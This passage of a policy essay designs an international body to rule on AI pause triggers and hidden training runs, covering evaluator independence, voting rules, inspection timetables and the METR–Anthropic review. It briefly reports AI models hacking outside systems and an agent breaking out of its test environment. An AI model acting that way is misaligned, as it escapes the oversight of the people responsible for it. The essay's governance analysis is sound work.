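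Cooling-off periods can cover both past and future jobs. A new recruit might stay out of cases involving a former employer for two years, and a departing official might wait a year before joining any laboratory. The second rule will put off good candidates unless the body pays them while they wait. If evaluators serve for seven years, like most OPCW staff, about 14 in every 100 will leave each year. Paying each of those leavers for an extra year would add about 14% to the wage bill, or $5.6 million for the team of 100. That seems a fair price, although no experiment comparable to Gujarat's supports it, and a year's wait reduces the appeal of a future job without removing it.

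### Whether anyone competent would be left

Strict conflict rules could disqualify nearly everyone who understands the subject. Suppose 1,000 people in the world can competently assess a frontier model, and the rules exclude the 700 who work for a laboratory or have left one within the past two years. If half of the other 300 refuse to give up shares or research grants from laboratories, 150 remain. If half of those are citizens of the country whose laboratory is under investigation, a rule excluding them, like the OPCW's for challenge inspections, would leave 75. That is enough for a panel but not for a staff of 100, and some specialities might have nobody.

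The numbers are invented, but the worry is serious. The body can reduce it by setting different conflict-of-interest rules for different jobs. People who vote on findings should meet the strictest standard, and 15 voters may be enough. Staff evaluators can work on most cases and stay out of the few where they have a tie. Laboratory employees can testify about their systems, with their interests on record, and leave before the vote. WHO's 2009 influenza advisers might have attracted much less suspicion if WHO had published their ties from the start.

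Many people could also be useful judges without having trained a frontier model. A security engineer can tell whether an agent broke out of its test environment, and a statistician can tell whether a test result supports the conclusion. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the measurements had the right expertise and did not audit any of the plants in the experiment. Universities and national laboratories could do similar work for an AI body.

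The 737 MAX case weakens the objection further. The FAA lacked knowledge of MCAS largely because Boeing's people had not passed it on. But in the other cases career officials described, the agency's own experts identified a problem and managers overruled them. Hiring more experts from industry would not have helped in those cases, but publishing the experts' dissents, as proposed earlier for inspectors, might have.

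The objection is strongest for very new techniques, which perhaps only the laboratory under investigation understands. The body may then have to rely on the laboratory's explanation. If so, the body should say this in its finding and treat that explanation as unproven, especially if the laboratory wants a pause lifted.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

Conflict-of-interest rules for staff do not stop a government from trying to remove the body's head. A laboratory that cannot influence the body directly may ask its government to do this, and governments may also have their own reasons. In 2000 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons unanimously gave their director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a second four-year term ending in May 2005. By early 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, wanted him removed. It accused him of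 managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale. Bustani has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which might have put inspectors there and weakened the case for war.

In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. The motion failed, with 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions, because it needed two thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference, which dismissed him with immediate effect on 22 April. The vote was 48 to 7 with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the participating states voted to remove him.

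Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. He argued that the members had given in to an American threat to withhold funding. The OPCW replied that the dismissal was a political decision the tribunal had no power to review. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected that reply and set the dismissal aside. The judges found the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague. They reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, so members cannot end it whenever they like. Members might end it for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not had.

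The judges did not rule on Bustani's claim about the American threat, though they wrote that the Conference had "felt bound" to act at American insistence. *Casenote: The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* says the ruling appeared to take the law in a new direction, since a tribunal for staff disputes had overturned a decision of the organisation's highest political body.

The ruling came too late to protect the institution. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and his successor had taken over within months of the dismissal. The tribunal awarded him his lost salary until May 2005, €50,000 for the injury and €5,000 in costs. The OPCW had to pay, and the government that had led the campaign against him lost only its share of the bill. A government that wanted to stop an AI body from ruling against its leading laboratory would gladly accept the same outcome.

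An AI treaty should therefore require a hearing before the director-general can be dismissed. Members could remove the director only for serious misconduct or incapacity, after an independent panel had found the charge proven, and by a vote of two thirds of all members. Abstentions would then count against removal, and the vote to remove Bustani would have failed. Because members do need a way to remove a corrupt or incompetent director, the panel should have to report within about 30 days, with a deputy in charge during that time if the accusation is grave. A single longer term would also help, as it would for appeal judges.

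A director with a secure post still needs money to pay the staff. If a government that supplies 22% of the budget stops paying, the body must cut spending or draw on savings. The levy would not prevent this, because a hostile government could refuse to pass on its laboratories' money. But a reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the missing 22% for about four and a half years, which is longer than an American president's term.

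## Bodies that exist or have been proposed for AI

The public bodies that test AI today are offices inside larger government departments, and almost none of them can order a laboratory to stop. In 2026 some laboratories also began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Researchers, nonprofit groups and the head of one laboratory have proposed stronger bodies.

### The government institutes

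| Body | Parent | Staff and money | Access to models | Power to halt work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Voluntary, sometimes before release | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | A much smaller staff; Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 | Voluntary, under agreements with individual companies | None |
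| EU AI Office | European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not working on safety | Can demand documents and test models sold in the EU | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market |

AISI and CAISI depend on laboratories to give them access voluntarily. Anthropic let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, but no law required it to. A laboratory that disliked AISI's findings could refuse to let it test the next model. CAISI's position is weaker still, because its parent department also promotes American technology abroad. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from CAISI's name and made it the industry's main government contact for testing.

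The EU AI Office has legal power under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their annual worldwide revenue. A panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk. This alert is the closest thing now in force to a ruling that a pause has been triggered, although the Commission decides how to respond.

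The Act's main gap is that it largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's September incident happened during a training run, so the AI Office probably could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the run. Even if the Commission withdrew an American model from sale in Europe, the developer could go on training its successor in California.

### The White House Accord

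On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) also made promises to President Trump by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

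The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In December the six companies agreed on dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to hold a first board review by the January date. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

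Under this arrangement, an outsider assesses the evidence, but the company still collects it and its directors decide how to respond. None of the four layers requires anyone to stop a training run after a bad report. The internal layers may also be weak when a warning is inconvenient. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

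The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A firm might audit controls it had helped to design, or agree to a scope that left out the largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the accord's own terms clearly show the gap. She proposes that auditors disclose their commercial ties before starting and state in each report what they did not examine, which would take little effort.

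### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An auditor hired under the accord may see only what the company chooses to show. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator itself, but this doesn't weaken its argument about when the problem arose.

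Anthropic has given independent evaluators the most access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biological-risk specialist, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received company equipment and a place to work.

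Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing, headcount and use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

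During the same stay, METR gave an opinion on a real trigger, Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. Its opinion was also not binding. Anthropic wrote the threshold and remained the only party that could rule on whether it had been crossed.

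In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two are socially too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

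Gyges is right about authority and staff numbers. The charge about independence is harder to sustain, because METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. These reviews are good evidence that METR's staff will disagree with Anthropic in writing, but not of what would happen if their disagreement could stop a training run, since METR has never had that power.

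Accenture raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Accenture has a business group, set up with Anthropic in 2025, that helps clients use Claude. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That is a combined total of at least $400 million a year, more than twice what the International Atomic Energy Agency spends on nuclear safeguards. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

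Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims because they are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra says evaluators should first investigate and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could help write the standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly. Anthropic's heavy redaction of METR's October assessment is hard to reconcile with this call for publication.

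### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed proposal for a new body comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It includes the full text of a draft treaty. The treaty would hold back AI much more capable than people at every mental task until someone knows how to build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

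The draft has no pause trigger because its drafters believe the danger is already serious enough. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations from the start. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could complete a run that needs approval but would be very unlikely to complete a banned one.

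A technical body would run the system day to day. It could pause a training run, and in an emergency it could change the rules for 30 days. This would let experts tighten a limit before diplomats finished negotiating. Speed matters because, at the pace METR has measured, AI time horizons grow by about a fifth in 30 days.

An Executive Council would sit above the technical body. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could add others. Each member would have a veto. If the technical body found signs of a forbidden run at a Chinese data centre and wanted to inspect it, China could veto the inspection, and the United States could do the same for a site in Texas. Neither could block an inspection this way under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the accused country has no vote. The veto would also limit the emergency power, since a change that either country disliked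 could lapse after a month.

Scher and colleagues accept the veto because they expect that neither the United States nor China would join without it. That expectation is reasonable given both countries' record on nuclear weapons, and a treaty without them would be nearly useless. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, while a joint pause that other countries ignored might last a couple of years.

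The drawback is that every country would be judged under the treaty except the two most able to break it. The United States and China would have to rely on their own intelligence to check on each other, and the draft is designed to support their using it independently. For those two, the council would work much like the Cold War commissions, but it could act quickly against a third country if both members agreed.

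Negotiators could keep the veto but attach a consequence to using it. If a council member blocked an inspection of its own territory, the treaty could treat this as a failure to let others verify compliance, and the other power could suspend a matching duty after, say, 14 days. Neither country would have to admit inspectors against its will, so both would keep their main reason for joining. But a government with nothing to hide would usually prefer an inspection to that suspension.

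The draft has other drawbacks, several of which its drafters admit. It would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through verification, and restrict some research as well as training. The drafters also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Institutes, assessors and citizens

A network of existing institutes could start sooner than a new organisation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes such a network as part of a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would require developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

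The AI safety institutes already employ people who can test frontier models. But they are part of their governments, and a network of them would have to judge laboratories that some of those governments are proud of. CAISI would judge American companies while answering to the Commerce Department. China was also not among the ten founding members of the institutes' international network, formed in November 2024. A treaty could partly fix the conflict of interest by having two foreign institutes test each model and keeping the home institute out of the decision, but bringing China in would require its agreement.

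Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, would replace the institutes with private assessors. Their plan for American regulation, which could later become international, offers four options. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. Another would require them to use perhaps 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety work whose results they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. An auditor who could see how the chips were being used could check compliance with either rule.

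The option that Lifland and colleagues consider ideal is harder to judge. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A constant 1% monthly risk would add up to about 11% in a year (1 − 0.99¹²), so a government would probably want a much lower limit. Nobody can observe a 1% risk to check who estimated it well. They warn that because the estimates are subjective, this scheme is more exposed than the others to a malicious or incompetent government. They say they spent less than a week on these ideas, which they present as a starting point.

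Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has argued for giving ordinary people a say through citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. This would protect well against capture, because a laboratory cannot befriend the members years in advance and few of them will be hoping for a job there. But an assembly would be too slow to rule on a trigger. France's 150-member citizens' convention on climate took about nine months to produce its proposals in 2019 and 2020. President Macron then dropped or weakened many of them.

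An assembly would be better suited to deciding how cautious the judge should be. That depends on how much worse a missed trigger is than a false pause, a question of values that technical experts have no special claim to answer. If a missed trigger is four times as bad, the judge should act when the probability that the trigger has been met reaches 20%, and if it is forty times as bad, about 2.4%. An assembly could settle the ratio before the treaty took effect and revisit it every few years. For an international treaty, it would also need members from China, and other governments would doubt that those members could speak freely.

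### Amodei's plan and its critics

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The plan would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would allow at most four to six such steps a year.

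A government that can block training could enforce a pause, so in principle the plan goes much further than the accord. But Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, which leaves that decision to Anthropic. The plan also relies on the US government as judge, which could show American companies that their American rivals had stopped. A Chinese laboratory would see only that the US government had approved companies from its own country.

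David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Critics who use the phrase fear that a large company will ask for rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Karpf similarly suspects that the proposals in Amodei's earlier essay all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require the tests it already runs, and that Anthropic will revise them if they get in its way. He adds that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

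Sacks and Karpf draw opposite conclusions from this. Sacks greeted the September accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Karpf wants a government that enforces rules the industry did not write. Karpf's position is stronger, because self-policing gives companies even more influence over the rules than lobbying does. But who wrote a rule does not determine whether it is good. The proposed wait would bind whichever company had the strongest model, which in late 2026 may well be Anthropic. It would also slow everyone trying to catch up, so it might preserve the leader's position.

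The Chinese government has more basic objections. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that hold others back. American chip export controls are an obvious target. Amodei would keep those controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety, and he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that China is being asked to accept inspections and remain behind the United States. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft answers this objection much better because it gives China an equal seat and holds both countries to the same limit.

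In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. It would mainly share technology, particularly with poorer countries, and coordinate national rules. The proposal includes no inspectors and nobody who could rule on a pause.

### Whether companies may agree to pause

If governments do nothing, the laboratories might try to agree on a pause among themselves, but American competition law is a serious obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and companies that jointly promise to delay their best products are restricting supply. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,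 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

That claim looks hard to prove because the subscribers have to show an agreement, and rivals can say similar things, or even act alike, without one. American courts also generally protect companies that ask the government for new laws, even when they ask together.

An actual pause agreement would face much greater antitrust risk, because good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not defend their ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Laboratories that agreed to stop a dangerous race would be making almost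 the same argument, though with far more at stake.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are defensible, because the antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on how to test models, which is much safer than agreeing on when to train them. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

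The US government could remove most of the antitrust risk without a new law. Under the Defense Production Act, it can approve a voluntary agreement among companies, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims. It did this in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A pause ordered by a public body would carry even less risk, since a company that stops because the law requires it has not conspired with anyone. A laboratory could also independently make a public promise to obey a public body's rulings. But if five laboratories negotiated identical promises, a court might well treat them as an agreement.

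## A trigger case and a breach case worked through

No public body has ever ruled on an AI pause, so the best way to compare the designs is to put the same two invented disputes through each. In the first, outside evaluators working at Alder, an American laboratory, report that an unreleased model may have pushed the automation of AI research past an agreed limit, and Alder says their test is wrong. In the second, China accuses the United States of hiding a forbidden training run in a disused aluminium smelter in Ohio. Both countries have signed a treaty with a 41-member council, the same size as the chemical weapons body's council.

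### One split council, seven voting rules

Suppose the council splits the same way in both cases, with 15 members for action, 12 against and 14 abstaining. Action means a pause in the Alder case and an inspection in the Ohio case.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result | Abstainers who would have to take a side to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light: three quarters of all members can stop the action | 31 against | Goes ahead | All 14 would not be enough |
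| Majority of votes cast | 14 of 27 | Goes ahead | 3 |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 18 of 27 | Fails | 9 |
| Majority of all members | 21 | Fails | 6 |
| Green light, scaled from the test ban | 25 | Fails | 10 |
| Two thirds of all members | 28 | Fails | 13 |
| Consensus | No objections | Fails | None could |

The green-light figure comes from the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), which requires 30 votes out of 51, or 58.8%. The same share of 41 is 24.1, so approval takes 25 votes. If the United States and China both sit on the council and neither may vote, the split becomes 14 to 11 and no result changes.

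If a majority of votes cast decides, the inspectors are narrowly allowed into Ohio. To block the inspection, Washington would need to persuade three of the 14 undecided governments to vote no, which would produce a tie. Under the red-light rule, it would need all 14 and five of China's supporters. The red-light rule is therefore the hardest to lobby against, but it also lets an accuser with little support start an inspection.

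That is reasonable for an inspection, which lasts days, but riskier for a pause, because 11 members could keep a laboratory shut against the wishes of the other 30. A red-light rule should apply to a pause only after independent experts have published their estimate of the danger.

Votes at the International Atomic Energy Agency suggest how often the choice of rule would matter. The scaled green-light threshold on its 35-member board is 21 votes, and three resolutions against Iran would have fallen short of it. A censure in June 2024 received 20 votes (USIP, *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*), the finding in June 2025 received 19 (UN Geneva, 2025), and the November 2025 resolution received 19 by Davenport's count. The first to reach 21 was the June 2026 resolution ordering Iran to declare its remaining uranium (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*,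 2026). A green-light rule could therefore have delayed any finding against Iran by a year.

These votes are an imperfect test because the resolutions' sponsors needed only a majority of votes cast. Once they had 19, they had little reason to press the governments that were abstaining. With a target of 21, they might have found two more. But a fixed target also lets votes fail by accident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one member did not vote in September 2026 because it was behind on its payments. Under a green-light rule, a vote missed for that reason has the same effect as a vote against.

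The test-ban treaty applies the green-light rule to starting an inspection, but not to every later step. The inspection team sends a progress report within 25 days, and the work continues unless a majority of all council members votes within 72 hours to stop it. Inspections are therefore hard to start and fairly hard to stop. An AI treaty would need to make them easier to start, because evidence may disappear while diplomats gather thirty votes.

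### What delay costs

Kinniment and colleagues found that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If development continues at that pace during a procedure lasting t months, capability on this measure grows by

2^(t/3.6).

The longest path through the Iran deal's complaint procedure took 65 days without extensions. Eighteen months is slightly longer than the average World Trade Organization panel takes. The last column assumes that an interim hold starts on the second day and only halves the pace of progress, because researchers forbidden to train a model can still think of better ways to train the next one.

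| Length of procedure | Growth if work continues | Growth if a hold halves the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times | 1.05 times |
| 65 days | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.7 times |

A hold that stopped all progress on the second day would limit growth to about 1%, however long the judges took. This matters because real procedures have been slow. METR's opinion on whether Anthropic had crossed its warning threshold came 113 days after the date it concerned, long enough for horizons to double.

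The formula measures the length of software tasks, and a model that handles tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous. The growth rate is also open to dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

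A constant gap like that would not change the formula, which uses only the rate of growth. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis otherwise supports METR's rate, could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time. If the true doubling time were 7.2 months, growth would be 1.2 times in 65 days and 5.7 times in 18 months, so 18 months would still be far too long.

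An interim hold also gives the laboratory a reason to hand over its records quickly, because it loses ground to its rivals each week the hold lasts. Without a hold, the laboratory benefits from prolonging the argument because its work continues. During a hold, the judges may become the ones who cause delay, so they need deadlines too.

### The trigger case: Alder disputes the test

The treaty in this case words its limit much like Anthropic's own policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's threshold requires that overall capabilities be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the acceleration plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

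Alder's evaluators estimate that its models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR obtained these figures for Anthropic from benchmark scores and its own judgement.

Alder objects that the best estimate is below 2 and that only AI's share of the acceleration should count, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. Alder also argues that the evaluators compared recent progress with an unusually slow period, which makes the acceleration look larger.

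Each of these objections has some merit, but the treaty's wording settles only the second. If the limit applies to overall progress, as Anthropic's does, the figure to compare with 2 is 1.9. The first objection depends on the standard of proof. If the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. A judge who goes by the best estimate, or who asks whether a breach is more likely than not, would let Alder continue, while a judge applying the 20% standard would stop it.

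The third objection is the hardest to answer, because it concerns the choice of method. METR's own estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The treaty would have to name the baseline period and the method before anyone knew which laboratory they would favour.

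The real dispute over Anthropic shows how widely honest readers can disagree. Brinsa recounts that in August the company publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version of its report, the company said it was plausible that the speed-up was already more than twofold, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators there. In November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

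If Alder judged itself, it could do what Anthropic did and announce that it was close to the limit but not over it. If the United States had a veto on the council, it could protect Alder without discussing the evidence. The split council would order a pause if the rule were a majority of votes cast but refuse one under the green-light rule, and neither vote would show whether 1.9 was the right number. Under the timetable below, experts make the estimate and the council's only power is to stop a pause.

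| Deadline | Who acts, and on what evidence | If nobody acts | Where it could stall, and what catches a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The evaluators send their report to the secretariat and Alder together, with test scores and the date staff first used each model | Either of Alder's two evaluators can report alone | Stall: Alder asks to edit the report first |
| Hour 24 | The director-general reads the report and orders a hold, or publishes reasons for refusing | The hold starts automatically | Check: no second hold on the same evidence |
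| Day 3 | Alder hands over the data listed in the treaty, with its objections | The panel treats the trigger as met | Stall: Alder withholds data as secret |
| Day 7 | A named panel weighs both sides' evidence, and each member publishes a probability | The hold lapses, unless Alder caused the delay | Check: the hold ends if the average is 20% or less |
| Day 14 | A second team reports on a different test, and the panel revises its estimates | The hold lapses, unless Alder caused the delay | Check: most remaining false alarms end here |
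| Day 15 | A three-month pause starts if the average is still above 20% | The pause starts | Check: 31 council members can stop it |
| Three months later | The secretariat publishes a fresh assessment | The pause lapses, unless Alder obstructed the assessment | Stall: Alder limits access to the model |

The hold would cover further training of the model and its use in AI research. Alder could keep serving customers with its released models.

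Suppose the panel's average on day 7 is 40%. If the second test catches 90% of models that are over the limit and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a positive result raises the probability to about 86%. A negative result cuts it to about 7%, and Alder goes back to work after two weeks. If the test catches only half of the models over the limit, a negative result still leaves the probability at 27%, so the pause would begin. Alder therefore has a strong interest in helping the second team run a good test.

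The schedule is very tight compared with current practice. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic on its assessment. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had access to the model for ten business days, which would take up the entire hold. Even with that access, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary.

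A panel could reach an opinion in a week only if the evaluators had already been working inside Alder for months and were updating an existing estimate. The second team would need standing access and a test it had already tried on earlier models. Without this preparation, the treaty would have to allow a longer hold, and a false alarm would harm Alder more.

Anthropic's evaluators also met the kind of obstacle the day 3 deadline should remove. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and that, midway through the work, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic was entitled to do this because the arrangement was voluntary. If Alder dropped a check on the treaty's list, the panel would treat the trigger as met.

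### The breach case: the smelter in Ohio

As evidence, China has satellite images of new cooling equipment at the smelter and an estimate that the site draws 70 megawatts. Nobody has declared the site as a data centre. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 70 megawatts could power 50,000 chips. With the same chips and limit as in the earlier examples, they could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The company that owns the smelter says it uses the site only to answer customers' questions.

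The designs differ greatly in how much of the run could finish before anyone looked inside. The figures in the table are for a run that began on the day of the accusation and a council that split 15 to 12.

| Design | What happens to China's request | Share of the run finished before inspectors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commission, as in the Cold War | The two sides discuss it | All |
| Two-power council with vetoes | The United States blocks it | All |
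| Complaint procedure from the Iran deal | China can withdraw its own concessions after 65 days | All, with a week to spare |
| Green light | The council rejects it within four days | All |
| Red light, on the chemical weapons timetable | Inspectors enter within about five days, if the team travels promptly | Up to about 9% |

The two inspection treaties also differ in whether an inspection must wait for the accused state's explanation. Under the test ban, the state has 72 hours to explain itself before the council votes. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* gives a state ten days to answer a formal question, but an accuser can skip that step, and the council's deliberations may not delay the inspection. The second approach is better for a data centre because the company can explain itself while the inspectors are travelling.

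A suitable timetable for AI would be faster than either treaty's:

| Deadline | Who acts, and on what evidence | If nobody acts | Where it could stall, and what catches a false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | China files its images and power estimate, and the secretariat orders the site to preserve all records | The secretariat can open the case itself on the same evidence | Check: the secretariat rejects a request with no evidence |
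| Hour 12 | The council reads the request and may stop the inspection with 31 votes | The inspection goes ahead | Check: this ends an obviously abusive request |
| Hour 36 | Inspectors reach the site, and training there stops while they meter its power and network lines | China can suspend a matching duty 14 days after a refusal | Stall: Washington cites national security |
| Day 3 | Inspectors enter, count the chips, examine the wiring and copy the logs | The secretariat reports that it cannot verify compliance | Stall: staff close rooms or delete logs |
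| Day 7 | The company and the US government answer the inspectors' questions with customer and power records | The secretariat reports without their answer | Check: the records may explain the power use |
| Day 10 | The secretariat publishes its findings and any dissents | The stop order lapses, unless the site obstructed the inspectors | Check: a false accusation normally ends here |
| Day 24 | A finding of breach takes effect, unless the council has postponed it | The finding takes effect | Stall: allies can win one 14-day postponement |
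| Day 54 | An appeal panel rules on the facts and the law | The order runs until its normal expiry date | Check: this can correct a mistaken finding |

If the run began at hour 0, the stop at hour 36 would interrupt it with less than 3% of the work done. A run that began weeks earlier would be further along, but it would also have left weeks of power records.

Suppose the accusation is false. The inspectors find the chips wired in groups of 128, with links between groups too slow for a large training run. Customer traffic accounts for 68 of the 70 megawatts. The missing 2 megawatts could power about 1,400 chips, which would need five and a half years to complete the forbidden run. The secretariat can therefore clear the site without accounting for all the power. If 30 megawatts were missing, they could power about 21,000 chips, which would need only about 135 days, and the company would have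 a serious case to answer.

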